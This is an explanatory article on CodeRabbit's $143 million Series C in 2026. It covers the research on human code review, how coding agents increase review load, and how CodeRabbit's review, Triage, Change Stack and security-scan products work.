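# CodeRabbit's $143 million Series C and the business of reviewing AI-written code

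## What code review is and how coding agents changed it

On 12 August 2026 CodeRabbit, a San Francisco company whose software reviews proposed changes to code, announced that it had raised $143 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Reuters reported that its investors were betting the rapid spread of AI coding tools would raise demand for software that monitors and fixes code.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, usually before it takes effect, and decides whether to accept it. In a book on its engineering practice, Google describes review as common across the industry but far from universal. The company requires it for almost every change, however small.

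### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a customer whose order comes to exactly $50 complains about a delivery charge. A developer searches the shop's repository, which holds the project's files and their full change history, and finds a line that checks whether the total is greater than 50, when it should check whether the total is greater than or equal to 50.

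She starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone, corrects the line there and saves the result as a commit, a labelled step in the project's history. From the old and new files her tools compute a diff, the list of lines that a change removes and adds:

```
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
```

Customers still see the old behaviour. To get the fix into the main version, she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that others can check before anyone accepts it. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service that hosts a large part of the world's repositories, each pull request has its own page. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page shows the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff, and whether the change can go into the main version yet.

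The automated checks include the build, which assembles the program from its files, and tests, which run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. A linter is a simple static analysis tool that catches things like unused variables and untidy formatting. All of these checks could have missed the delivery bug. If nobody wrote a test for an order of exactly $50, the shop's tests would pass with or without the bug.

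A colleague then reads the diff. He may ask for the missing test, or remember that the invoicing code makes the same comparison in a file outside the diff. He comments on particular lines, she replies or changes the code, and they repeat this until he approves. Then she merges the pull request, adding her change to the main version of the code, and the next release of the shop includes the fix.

Big companies put more conditions on approval. At Google, another engineer must confirm that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase must agree that it belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language must approve its style. One person usually covers all three. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed logs of about nine million changes reviewed at Google from 2014 to 2016. Despite these conditions, the median review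 took less than four hours. The median change touched 24 lines, and more than 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments.

### What reviewers hope for and what they get

Companies spend this time because review catches faults before they reach users, spreads knowledge of the code beyond its author, and makes a named person accountable for what ships.

Code review began as an organised hunt for errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes IBM's procedure. About four people took part: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They studied the material alone, then met for no more than two hours at a time while one of them paraphrased the code aloud, until they had covered all the logic. They got through about 150 lines an hour, noting errors without stopping to look for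 solutions. For operating-system software, one full inspection, including preparation and follow-up, took 90 to 100 person-hours.

Fagan argued that inspections were worth the expense because an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early on. Before anyone ran the program in one IBM project, inspections of its design and code had found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. The share was 82% for a smaller business program at the insurer Aetna. The share of real faults that a reviewer reports is now usually called recall. Any measurement of it, including Fagan's, can count only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. Fagan also warned that IBM's results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

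Few teams would now put four people in a room to review a change of 24 lines. Review has become informal, and each reader does it in software tools when time allows. Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft in 2013 for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, partly to learn whether this lighter kind still finds faults. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, more than chose any other reason. But only 14% of the comments concerned a defect, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with logic errors, mostly simple ones like the shop's $50 case, and five dealt with security.

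These percentages measure what reviewers write about, not the share of defects they catch. A team could devote a seventh of its comments to defects and catch nearly all of them, or hardly any. But the interviews are consistent with the counts, with developers complaining that colleagues looked for easy errors and commented on formatting while missing security problems. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked engineers about a change each had recently sent for review. All 44 who replied considered review valuable in general, and two said the comments on their change had found a bug.

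Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that a reviewer has to understand a change before finding anything beyond the obvious problems. Interviewees said understanding the change was their main difficulty, especially working out why the author had made it. About 91% of the surveyed programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers emailed the author or walked over to ask.

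Review also helps developers understand each other's code. The early employee who introduced it at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. The employee also hoped that more than one person would know each piece of code, and considered catching bugs welcome but secondary. In the company's logs, engineers in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and over time people came to know many files that they had reviewed but never edited. The knowledge passes mostly through reading the code. Only 12 of the 570 comments in the Microsoft sample were meant to teach the author something, although all but one of the interviewees gave learning as a reason to review.

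Approving a change also attaches a person's name to it. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) argue that review gives every line of code an owner who is responsible for its quality, security and maintenance, and that an AI system cannot be that owner because nobody can hold it accountable. They expect regulation to make this accountability more important, citing the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which they say requires regular security-focused reviews of software.

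Code review also affects how accountable engineers feel for their code. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers and then staged reviews with four groups of five or six. Each group's code was reviewed first by colleagues and then by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding tools. When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for it passed from the author to the group. That transfer broke down when the LLM was the reviewer, and the researchers concluded that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". The study is evidence of how engineers feel in a staged session, and it leaves open whether the code gets worse.

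The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, have made the principle a written rule. Each contribution to the kernel, the system's core, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which the contributor certifies the right to submit it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding that line and requires the human who submits the code to review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and shipped with Linux 7.0, though the developer who offered to write it down did not commit to enforcing it.

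### From autocomplete to agents

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as the original GitHub Copilot, were a form of autocomplete. As the developer typed, the tool suggested the next few words or lines, which she could accept with a keystroke. In the shop's case, such a tool might have suggested the corrected comparison once the developer had put her cursor on the faulty line. She would still have had to find that line, know how to correct it, run the tests and open the pull request. Autocomplete made typing faster, but the developer still had a chance to read each suggestion before accepting it and could explain the change to a reviewer afterwards.

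A coding agent plans, writes and tests code over many steps. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a loop around a language model. The model can read and write files, run commands and tests, and look up documentation, and it continues until it meets the goal or a stopping condition. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, and Copilot has since gained agent abilities. Given only the customer's complaint, an agent could search the repository for every comparison with 50, correct both the checkout and the invoicing code, write the missing test, run all the tests, fix whatever broke, open a pull request and write its description.

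A coding agent may work for hours on one task and submit the resulting pull request almost unaided, according to The Next Web's *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote*. The reviewer may well be the first person to see the code, whereas a programmer using an autocomplete tool sees it before the reviewer does. The change can also be much larger than one person could type in an afternoon. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments and took longer to respond as changes grew, which is why Google presses its engineers to keep them small.

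### One writer, one reader

Before coding agents, roughly one person wrote each change and roughly one person reviewed it, according to The Next Web. Google's logs support this: the median developer there wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median change had one reviewer. Because the same people wrote and reviewed code, a company that hired more developers also got more reviewers without having to plan for it.

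Coding agents let a team write more changes without adding people to review them. If each member of a ten-person team submits three changes a week, the team has 30 to review, or three per person. If agents let each member submit nine, the team has 90 to review, or nine per person. Google's developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on review, or roughly 40 minutes a change, so nine reviews would take about six hours. The tripling is hypothetical, and a team could reduce the time by reading faster or not reading everything, but either would sacrifice some of the benefits of review.

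Each review has also become harder to do well. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a reviewer can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses over time, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one attempt to the next. A reviewer at Microsoft in 2013 could walk over and ask the author why they had made a change. The person who gave an agent its task may know what the change was for but not why the code is written the way it is. The agent can explain if asked, but its explanation is more machine-written text to check. The author and the reviewer both used to know the code, but when an agent writes it, only the reviewer does, or nobody if the reviewer skims.

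CodeRabbit saw a business opportunity in code review before coding agents were common. In *CodeRabbit announces $16M Series-A funding led by CRV*, Putrevu (2024) wrote on the company's behalf that code generation tools had multiplied while developers still reviewed code by hand, using the same processes as ten years earlier. The company responded with an AI reviewer that uses language models to examine pull requests and comment on them.

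Researchers disagree about how much of the review work such software should take over. Monperrus wants to end compulsory human review for most changes. He argues that people who face a long queue of plausible agent-written code will approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their review becomes a bottleneck without providing a real check. He would have an independent agent review the code and call in a person for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code that legally requires a responsible human. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) also describes review as a growing bottleneck and proposes that reviewers supervise specialised agents, but it keeps people involved in key decisions to preserve judgment, accountability and the team's understanding of its code.

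Monperrus argues from existing studies rather than a new experiment. His argument is most persuasive on finding faults, where human reviewers had a modest record, and weaker on spreading knowledge of the code. He proposes that agents write an explanation of each change when it is merged, but engineers at Microsoft and Google learned the code by having to read it, and developers can skip an explanation as easily as a diff. He grants that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which they share knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

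## The August 2026 funding round and the bet behind it

CodeRabbit raised the $143 million in a Series C, usually the third lettered round in which a young company sells shares to investors. Atomico, a London venture capital firm, and Smash Capital co-led the round. According to The Next Web, Atomico does not often co-lead American rounds of this size.

### Who invested, and what the money is for

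In its press release, CodeRabbit (2026) named five other new investors: BMW i Ventures (the carmaker's venture fund), Datadog (which sells software for monitoring running systems), Hirtle Callaghan, SineWave Ventures and Scenic Management. Six earlier backers invested again: CRV, Scale Venture Partners, Flex Capital, Pelion Venture Partners, Harmony Partners and Engineering Capital. SiliconANGLE's *CodeRabbit bags $143M to help companies get a grip on the explosion* (2026) also lists some angel investors (people who invest their own money), including senior executives at Apple and Amazon.

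Luca Eisenstecken, a partner at Atomico, gets a seat on the board. Nasdaq Private Market's *CodeRabbit Stock*, a profile for people who trade shares in private companies, lists four other directors: the founders, Harjot Gill and Gur Singh, and a partner from each of the firms that led the two previous rounds. If that list is complete, investors will hold three of the five seats.

CodeRabbit plans to spend the money on international expansion, research and product development, but did not say how much each would get. It has opened an office in Moorgate, in London's financial district, and employs 50 people full-time in London and the EU. The Next Web reports that it intends to double that number and then enter Japan and Singapore. In its own announcement, CodeRabbit mentions Japan and "other key Asian markets".

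The only plan with a dollar figure was CodeRabbit's promise to spend more than $10 million over 12 months to keep its reviews and agent features free for open-source projects and their maintainers. That is about 7% of the round. The company says more than 150,000 open-source projects use it, so $10 million works out to roughly $67 per project for the year. CodeRabbit did not say whether the $10 million is what the free reviews cost it to run or what it would otherwise have charged for them.

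The free tier is also marketing. When Putrevu announced the Series A in 2024, he listed free use for public repositories among the things that had worked, because it built the brand and brought in feedback that improved the product.

### From Netsil to the Series B

Gill, the chief executive, had previously founded Netsil, whose software found and monitored the applications a business ran across several cloud services. He sold it in 2018 to Nutanix, which makes software for data centres. He then worked at Nutanix as senior director of technology, according to TechCrunch's *CodeRabbit raises $16M to bring AI to code reviews* (2024). Singh had led software teams at Alegeus, a healthcare payments company.

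Gill also co-founded FluxNinja, as CodeRabbit noted in its Series A press release. FluxNinja's main product, Aperture, limited how many requests a program sent to AI models, stored answers for reuse and put the most important requests first. CodeRabbit, which Gill and Singh founded in 2023, had used Aperture since its launch because OpenAI capped the number of requests a customer could send. In March 2024 CodeRabbit bought FluxNinja. Putrevu (2024), in *FluxNinja joins CodeRabbit*, said the purchase would help the company add features faster while its user base grew.

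CodeRabbit raised $4 million that same month, according to Nasdaq Private Market. CRV led the $16 million Series A in August 2024, with Flex Capital and Engineering Capital also investing. Gill told TechCrunch that about 600 organisations were paying for the product. TechCrunch was sceptical and cited experiments in which Graphite, another code review company, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review code. The model caught some minor logic errors and spelling mistakes but raised many false alarms, which further training barely reduced.

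Thirteen months later, in September 2025, CodeRabbit announced a $60 million Series B led by Scale Venture Partners. Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, also took part. The round valued CodeRabbit at $550 million. The company had more than 8,000 paying customers by then.

CodeRabbit's explanation of why developers needed its product changed over time. According to CodeRabbit's *Raising our $60M Series B* (2025), the founders began with the idea that developers hate reviewing code, so software should take over the repetitive comments about naming and style. By 2025 they were selling the product as a way to relieve a backlog of reviews, and wrote that senior engineers who used to review 5 to 10 pull requests a day now faced 20 to 30. Even the lower range is far above the median of four reviews a week in Google's logs. Senior engineers do review more than the median developer, but the founders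 gave no source for their numbers, so they are better read as an illustration than a measurement.

CodeRabbit put its total funding at $88 million after the Series B, although the $4 million, $16 million and $60 million rounds add up to $80 million. Nasdaq Private Market lists two smaller Series B entries with the same date as the main one, for $8 million and $120,000, which account for the difference.

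### Nvidia and BMW

Reports differ on whether Nvidia bought more shares in August 2026. CFi.CN's *英伟达支持CodeRabbit获1.43亿融资估值15亿美元* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial portal, lists Nvidia as an investor in the Series C alongside BMW i Ventures and Datadog. Nvidia does not appear in the investor lists in the press release, the founders' blog post or the deals newsletter from Axios (2026).

Its absence from those lists doesn't settle the matter, because CodeRabbit introduced its names with the word "including" and left out the Apple and Amazon executives. But Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised CodeRabbit on the deal, named the same six existing investors without that qualifier, and Nvidia is not one of them. CodeRabbit also had good reason to mention Nvidia as an investor if it could, since it had put NVentures in the first sentence of its Series B announcement and named Nvidia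 as a customer in August 2026.

Nvidia, which invested in CodeRabbit in 2025, almost certainly did not buy into this round. The Next Web describes it as an existing investor. The Chinese item may come from Bloomberg's story, whose headline, reprinted by CodeRabbit, begins "Nvidia-backed startup". The 2025 investment made that accurate, but a reader could easily take it to refer to the new money.

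Nvidia and BMW are also customers. This is some evidence in the product's favour, since a fund can ask its parent company's engineers whether the software works before investing. Kasper Sage, managing partner of BMW i Ventures, said CodeRabbit had become "a key technology" in helping developers improve their code, but his fund owns shares in the company, so his praise carries less weight than it would from a customer with none. Nvidia is also a supplier, as CodeRabbit adapted one of Nvidia's language models for a high-volume task within its product.

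When a company's backers are also its customers, some of its sales may depend on the relationship rather than the product. Only two of CodeRabbit's more than 17,000 customers are also backers, so the overlap cannot explain the growth in customer numbers. It could matter more for revenue if either contract is very large, but CodeRabbit did not disclose their size. The customer count doesn't reveal it either, because a company with ten developers using the product counts the same as one with ten thousand.

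### What the $1.5 billion means

Axios reports the $1.5 billion as a post-money valuation, the price put on the whole company, counting the cash just invested. Taking away the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, the price of the company as it stood before the deal:

$1,500 million − $143 million = $1,357 million

The investors in the round paid $143 million for about 9.5% of a $1.5 billion company. This section's calculations assume that CodeRabbit issued new shares for all of the money. The company described the whole sum as new capital and mentioned no sales by existing shareholders. If employees or early investors had sold some of the shares, CodeRabbit would have received less cash, and its pre-money valuation would have been correspondingly higher.

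The valuation is 2.7 times the $550 million of eleven months earlier, but part of that increase is the $143 million raised in this round. Series B investors such as NVentures can estimate their gain by comparing the $550 million with the new pre-money valuation. On paper, their Series B shares are worth about 2.5 times what they paid, provided that the $550 million was also a post-money valuation and the company issued few shares in between.

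Adding the new round to the earlier $88 million brings the total raised to about $231 million, of which the Series C supplied 62%.

A valuation of this kind applies the price of the newest shares to every share, although the newest shares usually come with extra rights, so it isn't necessarily what a buyer would pay for the whole company. Rothschild & Co notes that private post-money valuations systematically overstate true value for this reason. One common right is to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the Series C shares carry that right and CodeRabbit is sold for only $500 million. The Series C investors' 9.5% stake would be worth about $48 million if all shares were treated equally, but they could take back their $143 million instead, leaving less for founders and employees. That protection makes their shares worth more than ordinary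 ones, so applying their price to every share makes the total too high.

The protection only limits losses. For the Series C investors to triple their money, CodeRabbit would have to be worth about $4.5 billion, or more if it issues new shares.

The same Axios newsletter reported that Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds software from plain-language descriptions, raised $400 million at a $13.3 billion valuation, nearly nine times CodeRabbit's. Blacksmith, which runs a platform for testing code, raised money at a $550 million valuation, the same as CodeRabbit's a year earlier. CodeRabbit's valuation was not extreme for its field that week, though three companies are too few to show how investors value tools that write code relative to tools that check it.

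### The investors' case in five premises

The founders, Gill and Singh (2026), set out their argument in a blog post, *Code is abundant. Judgment is scarce*, on the day of the announcement. When software was expensive to write, they argue, teams decided what they wanted before anyone wrote it. Now an agent can turn a customer complaint or a system alert into a pull request almost at once, and so can a designer or a marketer with an agent's help. Code therefore arrives before anyone has decided whether it is worth having, and the team has to decide when it reviews the pull request. The human attention available for those decisions has not grown with the amount of code.

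Gill and Singh want people to remain responsible for a program's purpose, its architecture and the risks worth taking, while software checks the details and directs people to the changes that need their attention. The products CodeRabbit launched the same day, which rank and explain changes and scan code after release, follow from this argument. Monperrus goes further than Gill and Singh and would end compulsory human review for most changes.

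The investors emphasise different parts of the case. Eisenstecken expects organisations to need independent checks on software "regardless of which model produced it". Brad Twohig, founding partner at Smash Capital, stressed security, and wants one system to look for weaknesses across a repository, confirm that they are real and send the fixes back through review. In its announcement, CodeRabbit argues that this is urgent because language models have made it cheaper for attackers as well as defenders to find vulnerabilities. A year earlier, Vitus and Basta (2025) wrote in *Announcing our investment in CodeRabbit* that Scale led the Series B because review had increasingly become the bottleneck in software development. They granted that there was "no shortage of competitors" but thought CodeRabbit was ready to pull far ahead of them.

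All of these people own shares in the company or represent funds that do. They could also point to revenue, which had grown more than fivefold in a year. But that growth started from a small base and may not continue, and the $1.5 billion valuation depends on future results. Their case rests on five premises, all of which must hold. The investors could be right about the increase in code and still lose money, for instance if companies are satisfied with the reviews that come free with their coding agents.

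1. Coding agents produce changes faster than people can review them. If teams can keep up by asking for smaller changes or by starting fewer of them, they have less reason to buy help.

2. The code that agents write has faults worth paying to catch. A large volume of code does not create this need by itself, because sound code needs little checking however much of it there is. The faults must also cost more than the reviews do, which is likelier in a payment system than in a prototype that a team will throw away next week.

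3. AI reviewers catch enough of those faults. They must do so without raising so many false alarms that developers stop reading the comments, which was the trouble with GPT-4 in Graphite's experiments. How much is enough depends on whether the software assists a human reviewer or replaces one.

4. Buyers want a reviewer that is separate from the maker of the code. Eisenstecken's argument depends on this premise more than any other. A company could accept the first three and still be content for the firm that supplies its coding agent to check the agent's work as well.

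5. A separate company can keep that business. Buyers may want independence and find several firms offering it, which would push prices down. CodeRabbit also depends on companies that could compete with it: it was among the first to adopt OpenAI's GPT-5 for its reviews, and OpenAI sells a coding agent of its own.

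## How CodeRabbit checks, ranks and explains a change

The sample comment on CodeRabbit's home page, *Governance & Control for Agentic Development*, concerns a website's login code. When a user logs in, the site opens a session, a period during which it treats requests from her browser as hers. Sessions are usually short, so the site also gives the browser a refresh token, which the browser can exchange for a new session without asking for her password again. The token has an expiry date. The function in the example reads the user's identity from the token and issues a session without looking at the date, so anyone holding an old token, perhaps copied from a lost laptop, could keep getting in. CodeRabbit proposes one extra line, which refuses a token whose time is up. In simplified form:

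```
+ if token.expiry <= now: refuse
  start_session(token.user)
```

The home page shows the finished comment but not the work that led to it. Suppose a coding agent wrote the function as part of a pull request to let an online shop's customers stay logged in for 30 days. Whether the missing expiry check is a real fault depends on code elsewhere. Many programs pass every token through a library that rejects expired ones before other code can use them. If this program does, the warning is a false alarm. A reviewer can't tell from the diff alone, so much of a CodeRabbit review consists of gathering information from outside it.

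### From pull request to comment

A team connects CodeRabbit to its repository once. According to CodeRabbit's *Overview*, the software then reviews each new pull request in full and publishes its comments within minutes. When the author adds commits, it focuses on the new changes. Developers can pause the reviews or question a comment by mentioning the CodeRabbit account in the discussion. They can also run a review from their editor or the command line before they open a pull request.

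CodeRabbit starts each review by copying the whole repository into an isolated environment. *How CodeRabbit Actually Works*, by The AI Engineer, describes this environment as a microVM, a small virtual machine that exists for one review, with eight virtual processors, 32 GiB of memory and a one-hour time limit. The isolation is necessary because the software builds the project, and code in a public repository may come from a stranger. A second layer confines the separate processes inside the machine. The AI Engineer puts the peak load at ten review requests a second. That is plausible, since Gill and Singh report more than two million reviews a week, an average of a little over three a second.

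Inside the copy, the software builds a code graph, a map of which functions call which others. CodeRabbit told Data Phoenix that it uses the graph to understand dependencies, then looks for the purpose of the change, for instance in a linked ticket. For the login function, the graph should lead back to the code that decodes the token and forward to every page that relies on the session. Teams can also link related repositories, which would help if the shop kept its login library in a separate repository and used it in several products.

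The software also runs conventional static analysis tools. The AI Engineer counts more than 20, *Overview* more than 40, and CodeRabbit's *The System Behind Every Review Comment* more than 50. CodeRabbit has probably added tools over time. These tools might well report nothing in the login example. A fixed rule can easily catch a forbidden line, such as a password written into the code, but the problem in the login function is that a necessary line is missing.

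Next the software collects what the team already knows. CodeRabbit says its sources include tickets, earlier pull requests and "learnings" from conversations with developers. The AI Engineer reports that the software assembles 10 to 15 pieces of information for each change, and that this takes most of the computing. The ticket for the login change would be especially useful because it gives the 30-day limit that the code fails to enforce.

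According to its documentation, CodeRabbit also finds and applies the instruction files that teams write for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. It added the rules folder of Anthropic's Claude Code in October, according to its release notes (CodeRabbit, 2026). Teams no longer have to write the same rules twice, but an error in the rules now reaches both the agent that writes the code and the software that reviews it.

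Learnings involve a similar risk. If a developer replies that the shop's library already rejects expired tokens, CodeRabbit can store the reply and stop raising the point. But if the developer is wrong, or someone later replaces the library, the stored reply could suppress a correct warning.

CodeRabbit uses several models. It lists separate agents for reviewing, verifying, answering questions, checking the conditions for a merge and making changes after the review. Using the strongest model for every small decision would be slow and expensive, and the company has adapted a cheaper one for some of them. According to The Next Web, CodeRabbit post-trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, meaning it trained the finished model further, for one of its highest-volume routing jobs. Routing generally means deciding where a piece of work should go next.

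CodeRabbit tests stronger models before relying on them for the reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) tested OpenAI's model for the company on a set of labelled bugs. The model caught slightly more bugs but cost more to use. The result interested them mainly because an edit that seems fine on its own can cause a failure in a file it doesn't change.

A language model can convincingly describe a fault that doesn't exist, so CodeRabbit checks each suggestion before posting it. In the login example, the software should reopen the code that decodes the token and drop the comment if that code tests the expiry date. Users can see the effect of this step in the command-line version, which since September has counted unverified findings separately and offered no automatic fix for them. CodeRabbit advertises that checking makes its reviews more accurate than others,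 but nobody has measured whether it does.

A comment that passes the check appears beside the line it concerns. CodeRabbit sorts comments into potential issues, refactoring suggestions (ways to make working code clearer or faster) and nitpicks. It posts nitpicks only if the team has chosen a stricter mode. It also rates each comment's severity as critical, major, minor, trivial or informational. The login comment on the home page is a potential issue rated major. CodeRabbit defines major problems as those that affect functionality or performance, and critical ones as those that could cause system failures, data loss or security breaches. A login function that accepts expired tokens is arguably a critical problem.

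The rating matters if the team wants CodeRabbit to block unsafe merges. Its Security check can do this, but it is off by default and its default blocking threshold is critical. To block the login change over a comment rated major, the team would have to turn on the check, lower the threshold and set GitHub to require a pass before merging.

### Fixing and resubmitting

The developer can accept the suggested line with a click, write her own correction or hand the comment to an agent. In October CodeRabbit renamed its two automatic options "Fix comments" and "Autofix". "Fix comments" tries once to resolve the comments she selects. "Autofix" corrects the faults that CodeRabbit or human reviewers have raised and repairs failed checks, repeating until the pull request is ready.

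Coding agents from other companies can use CodeRabbit in the same way, through its integrations for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. CodeRabbit advertises that these let AI write, review and fix code "autonomously without human intervention". In the shop's case, the agent would read the comment, add the expiry check and resubmit, and CodeRabbit would review the new commit. According to CodeRabbit's press release, these loops happen before human review, so that people can spend their time on what the change does and whether to ship it.

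This should save the human reviewer from reading a version that CodeRabbit and the agent could improve without her. But the loop acts only on faults that a person or a tool has noticed. If CodeRabbit had missed the lack of an expiry check, the agent would have had no reason to add one, and the pull request would have looked finished when it reached her. When CodeRabbit's own agent writes the correction, the company is also reviewing its own code, which weakens its claim to be an independent reviewer.

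### Triage

Triage, the first of the products in the August announcement, puts all of an organisation's open pull requests into one queue and suggests which to deal with first. Gill and Singh promised that it would score changes by value, urgency, risk, dependencies, readiness and reviewer fit. According to the documentation, CodeRabbit sets a priority from P0 (most urgent) to P3 based on the severity of the faults it found, the priority of any linked ticket in the issue trackers Jira or Linear, and how much other work is waiting for the change. Administrators can add ranking rules in plain language, and reviewers can set priorities themselves.

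Each pull request has a card in the queue. According to CodeRabbit's *Cards and signals*, a card can show the risk that remains after the review, the "blast radius" (how far the effects of the change reach), how much effort a review will take and how deep it should be. None of these measures the change's value to the business. The closest input is the priority in Jira or Linear, which is usually a person's judgment of that value.

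CodeRabbit would probably recommend deep review for the login change, because so much of the shop depends on it. When the agent pushes its correction, Triage hides the severity, blast radius and security risk until CodeRabbit has reviewed the new commit. This keeps the card from showing a fault the agent has removed, or a low risk for code CodeRabbit hasn't reviewed.

A card also gives a reason for its rank. In the samples on the home page, a P0 change and a P1 change have the same reason, that reviewing them early may settle assumptions affecting nearby pull requests and reduce rework. A reviewer can't tell from this why the P0 change should come first.

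Triage then recommends a next step, such as finding a reviewer, repairing failed checks, answering feedback, merging or closing. CodeRabbit's *Actions on a pull request* ranks the owners of the affected files as the strongest candidates for reviewer, followed by people already involved and recent contributors to the same code. This ranking fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding that reviewers who know the files give deeper feedback.

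Since 28 September, CodeRabbit has let administrators write rules that merge a pull request once it passes the required checks and reviews, have an agent repair an inactive one, or close a stale one after 24 hours' notice. In November it added instructions that define what its software should treat as risky in a particular codebase. The software can then approve routine changes by itself, hold back the risky ones and let a rule merge the rest, according to Releasebot's *CodeRabbit Release Notes* (2026).

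If a team turns these settings on and the hosting service's own restrictions allow it, a change can go from a coding agent into the main version of a program without anyone reading it. This is close to what Monperrus proposed for most code, and the feature is already documented. The danger is that a serious fault may be small. The shop's login function is only a few lines long and might look routine, so the shop would be wise to have CodeRabbit require a person to review every change to login code.

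Some of CodeRabbit's defaults are looser than a cautious company would choose. By default, the author of a pull request can tell CodeRabbit to approve it, though teams have been able to turn that option off since 1 October. In November CodeRabbit added a setting that takes the review rules from the main version of the repository instead of the author's branch, so that authors can't relax the rules for their own pull requests.

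CodeRabbit also warns users not to rely on a card that shows no failed checks, because the list of checks may be incomplete. When someone clicks to merge, Triage gets the current status from the hosting service and blocks the merge if the code has changed since the card was shown.

CodeRabbit said in its August press release that Triage was available immediately, but its release notes date the launch to 15 September, for organisations using GitHub's cloud service. A beta version for GitLab, a rival hosting service, followed two weeks later.

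### Change Stack

Change Stack helps the human reviewer. GitHub lists a pull request's changed files alphabetically, regardless of how they fit together. CodeRabbit argues that reviewers therefore have to reconstruct the author's reasoning before they can judge the code, and that senior engineers often approve anything over 500 lines without a proper look. The company offers no measurement for the second claim, but the first agrees with Bacchelli and Bird, whose interviewees said that understanding a change was their main difficulty.

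The software uses a model to group the changes by meaning. In its documentation, CodeRabbit now calls the product CodeRabbit Explain and describes the result as a stack of numbered layers. Each layer is a step a developer would recognise, and foundational code comes before the code that relies on it. A layer can include files from several folders. Summaries and review comments are attached to particular lines, and the reviewer can ask questions about any part of the change.

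For the shop, the first layer might define the new token and its 30-day expiry date. The next might contain the function that exchanges a token for a session, and the last might contain the login page. Each layer would include its own tests. A reviewer who has just read that tokens expire can more easily notice that the next function doesn't check the date. In an alphabetical list, she might see the function before learning that tokens expire.

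The grouping is a model's interpretation, and a later review of the same pull request may group the changes differently. The display also leaves out files that the team has told CodeRabbit to ignore, so a reviewer who reads only the layers may approve changes without seeing them. The layers show a fixed snapshot of one commit, but an approval applies to the pull request as it stands when the reviewer approves it. CodeRabbit therefore blocks merging from an outdated snapshot.

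This is the most widely available of the three August products. CodeRabbit turns it on for every customer whose pull requests it reviews, on all the main hosting services, although the interface still labels it a preview. How it works is well documented. Gill and Singh's claim that it lets people understand a massive change "in minutes" is so far only advertising, because a reviewer can feel she understands a clear explanation without having checked whether it is true.

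### Security and Deep Scans

All of this begins with a pull request, so if the shop had merged its login function three years ago, before it used CodeRabbit, reviews of new changes might never lead anyone back to it. CodeRabbit Secure, formerly CodeRabbit Security, checks pull requests for security problems and also scans code already in use. The company calls its scan of a whole repository a Deep Scan.

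*Introducing CodeRabbit Security* (Khanna, 2026) explains the process using an online shop's order page. The page requires a login and handles the order number safely, so a scanner with fixed rules may find nothing wrong. But as with the expired token, a check is missing. The code never confirms that the order belongs to the person asking for it, so any customer could change the number in the request and read someone else's order.

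A Deep Scan looks for such faults in stages. Agents first map where outside input enters the program, the checks it passes through and the data it can reach. Other agents then search for particular kinds of weakness by following the input from where it enters to where it could do harm. For the login function, they would follow the token from the browser to the new session and look for an expiry check along the way.

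Before reporting a suspected fault, a verifier reopens the code and tries to rule the fault out. It checks whether an attacker can reach the function, whether another part of the program already protects it, and whether the conditions for an attack can occur. It rejects suspected faults that rest on unused code or unsupported assumptions. An agent can then write a fix for eligible findings and submit it as a pull request for ordinary review.

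This verification relies on reading the code. In October CodeRabbit added a way to test a finding on a running program. The software writes a guide that lists the setup, steps and expected result, and developers can follow it themselves or have CodeRabbit run it. For the login fault, the steps would be to present an expired token and check whether the shop issues a session. The result can be reproduced, not reproduced or inconclusive. If the shop refuses the token only because its database is down, the test doesn't show whether the expiry check works, and CodeRabbit says the result should be inconclusive. It also cautions that a result of "not reproduced" does not mean the code is safe.

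A scan goes out of date as the team merges new code, so CodeRabbit tracks how much of the security-relevant code it has recently verified. On GitHub, it can also start smaller "delta" scans after a set number of days or commits. CodeRabbit says that changes without matching evidence reduce the coverage of verified code and are not proven safe. It is less careful on its home page, where a sample dashboard describes a codebase as "mostly healthy" although only 46% of the code is marked healthy and 40% is unscanned. The dashboard also shows no critical problems at the top but 2% critical further down.

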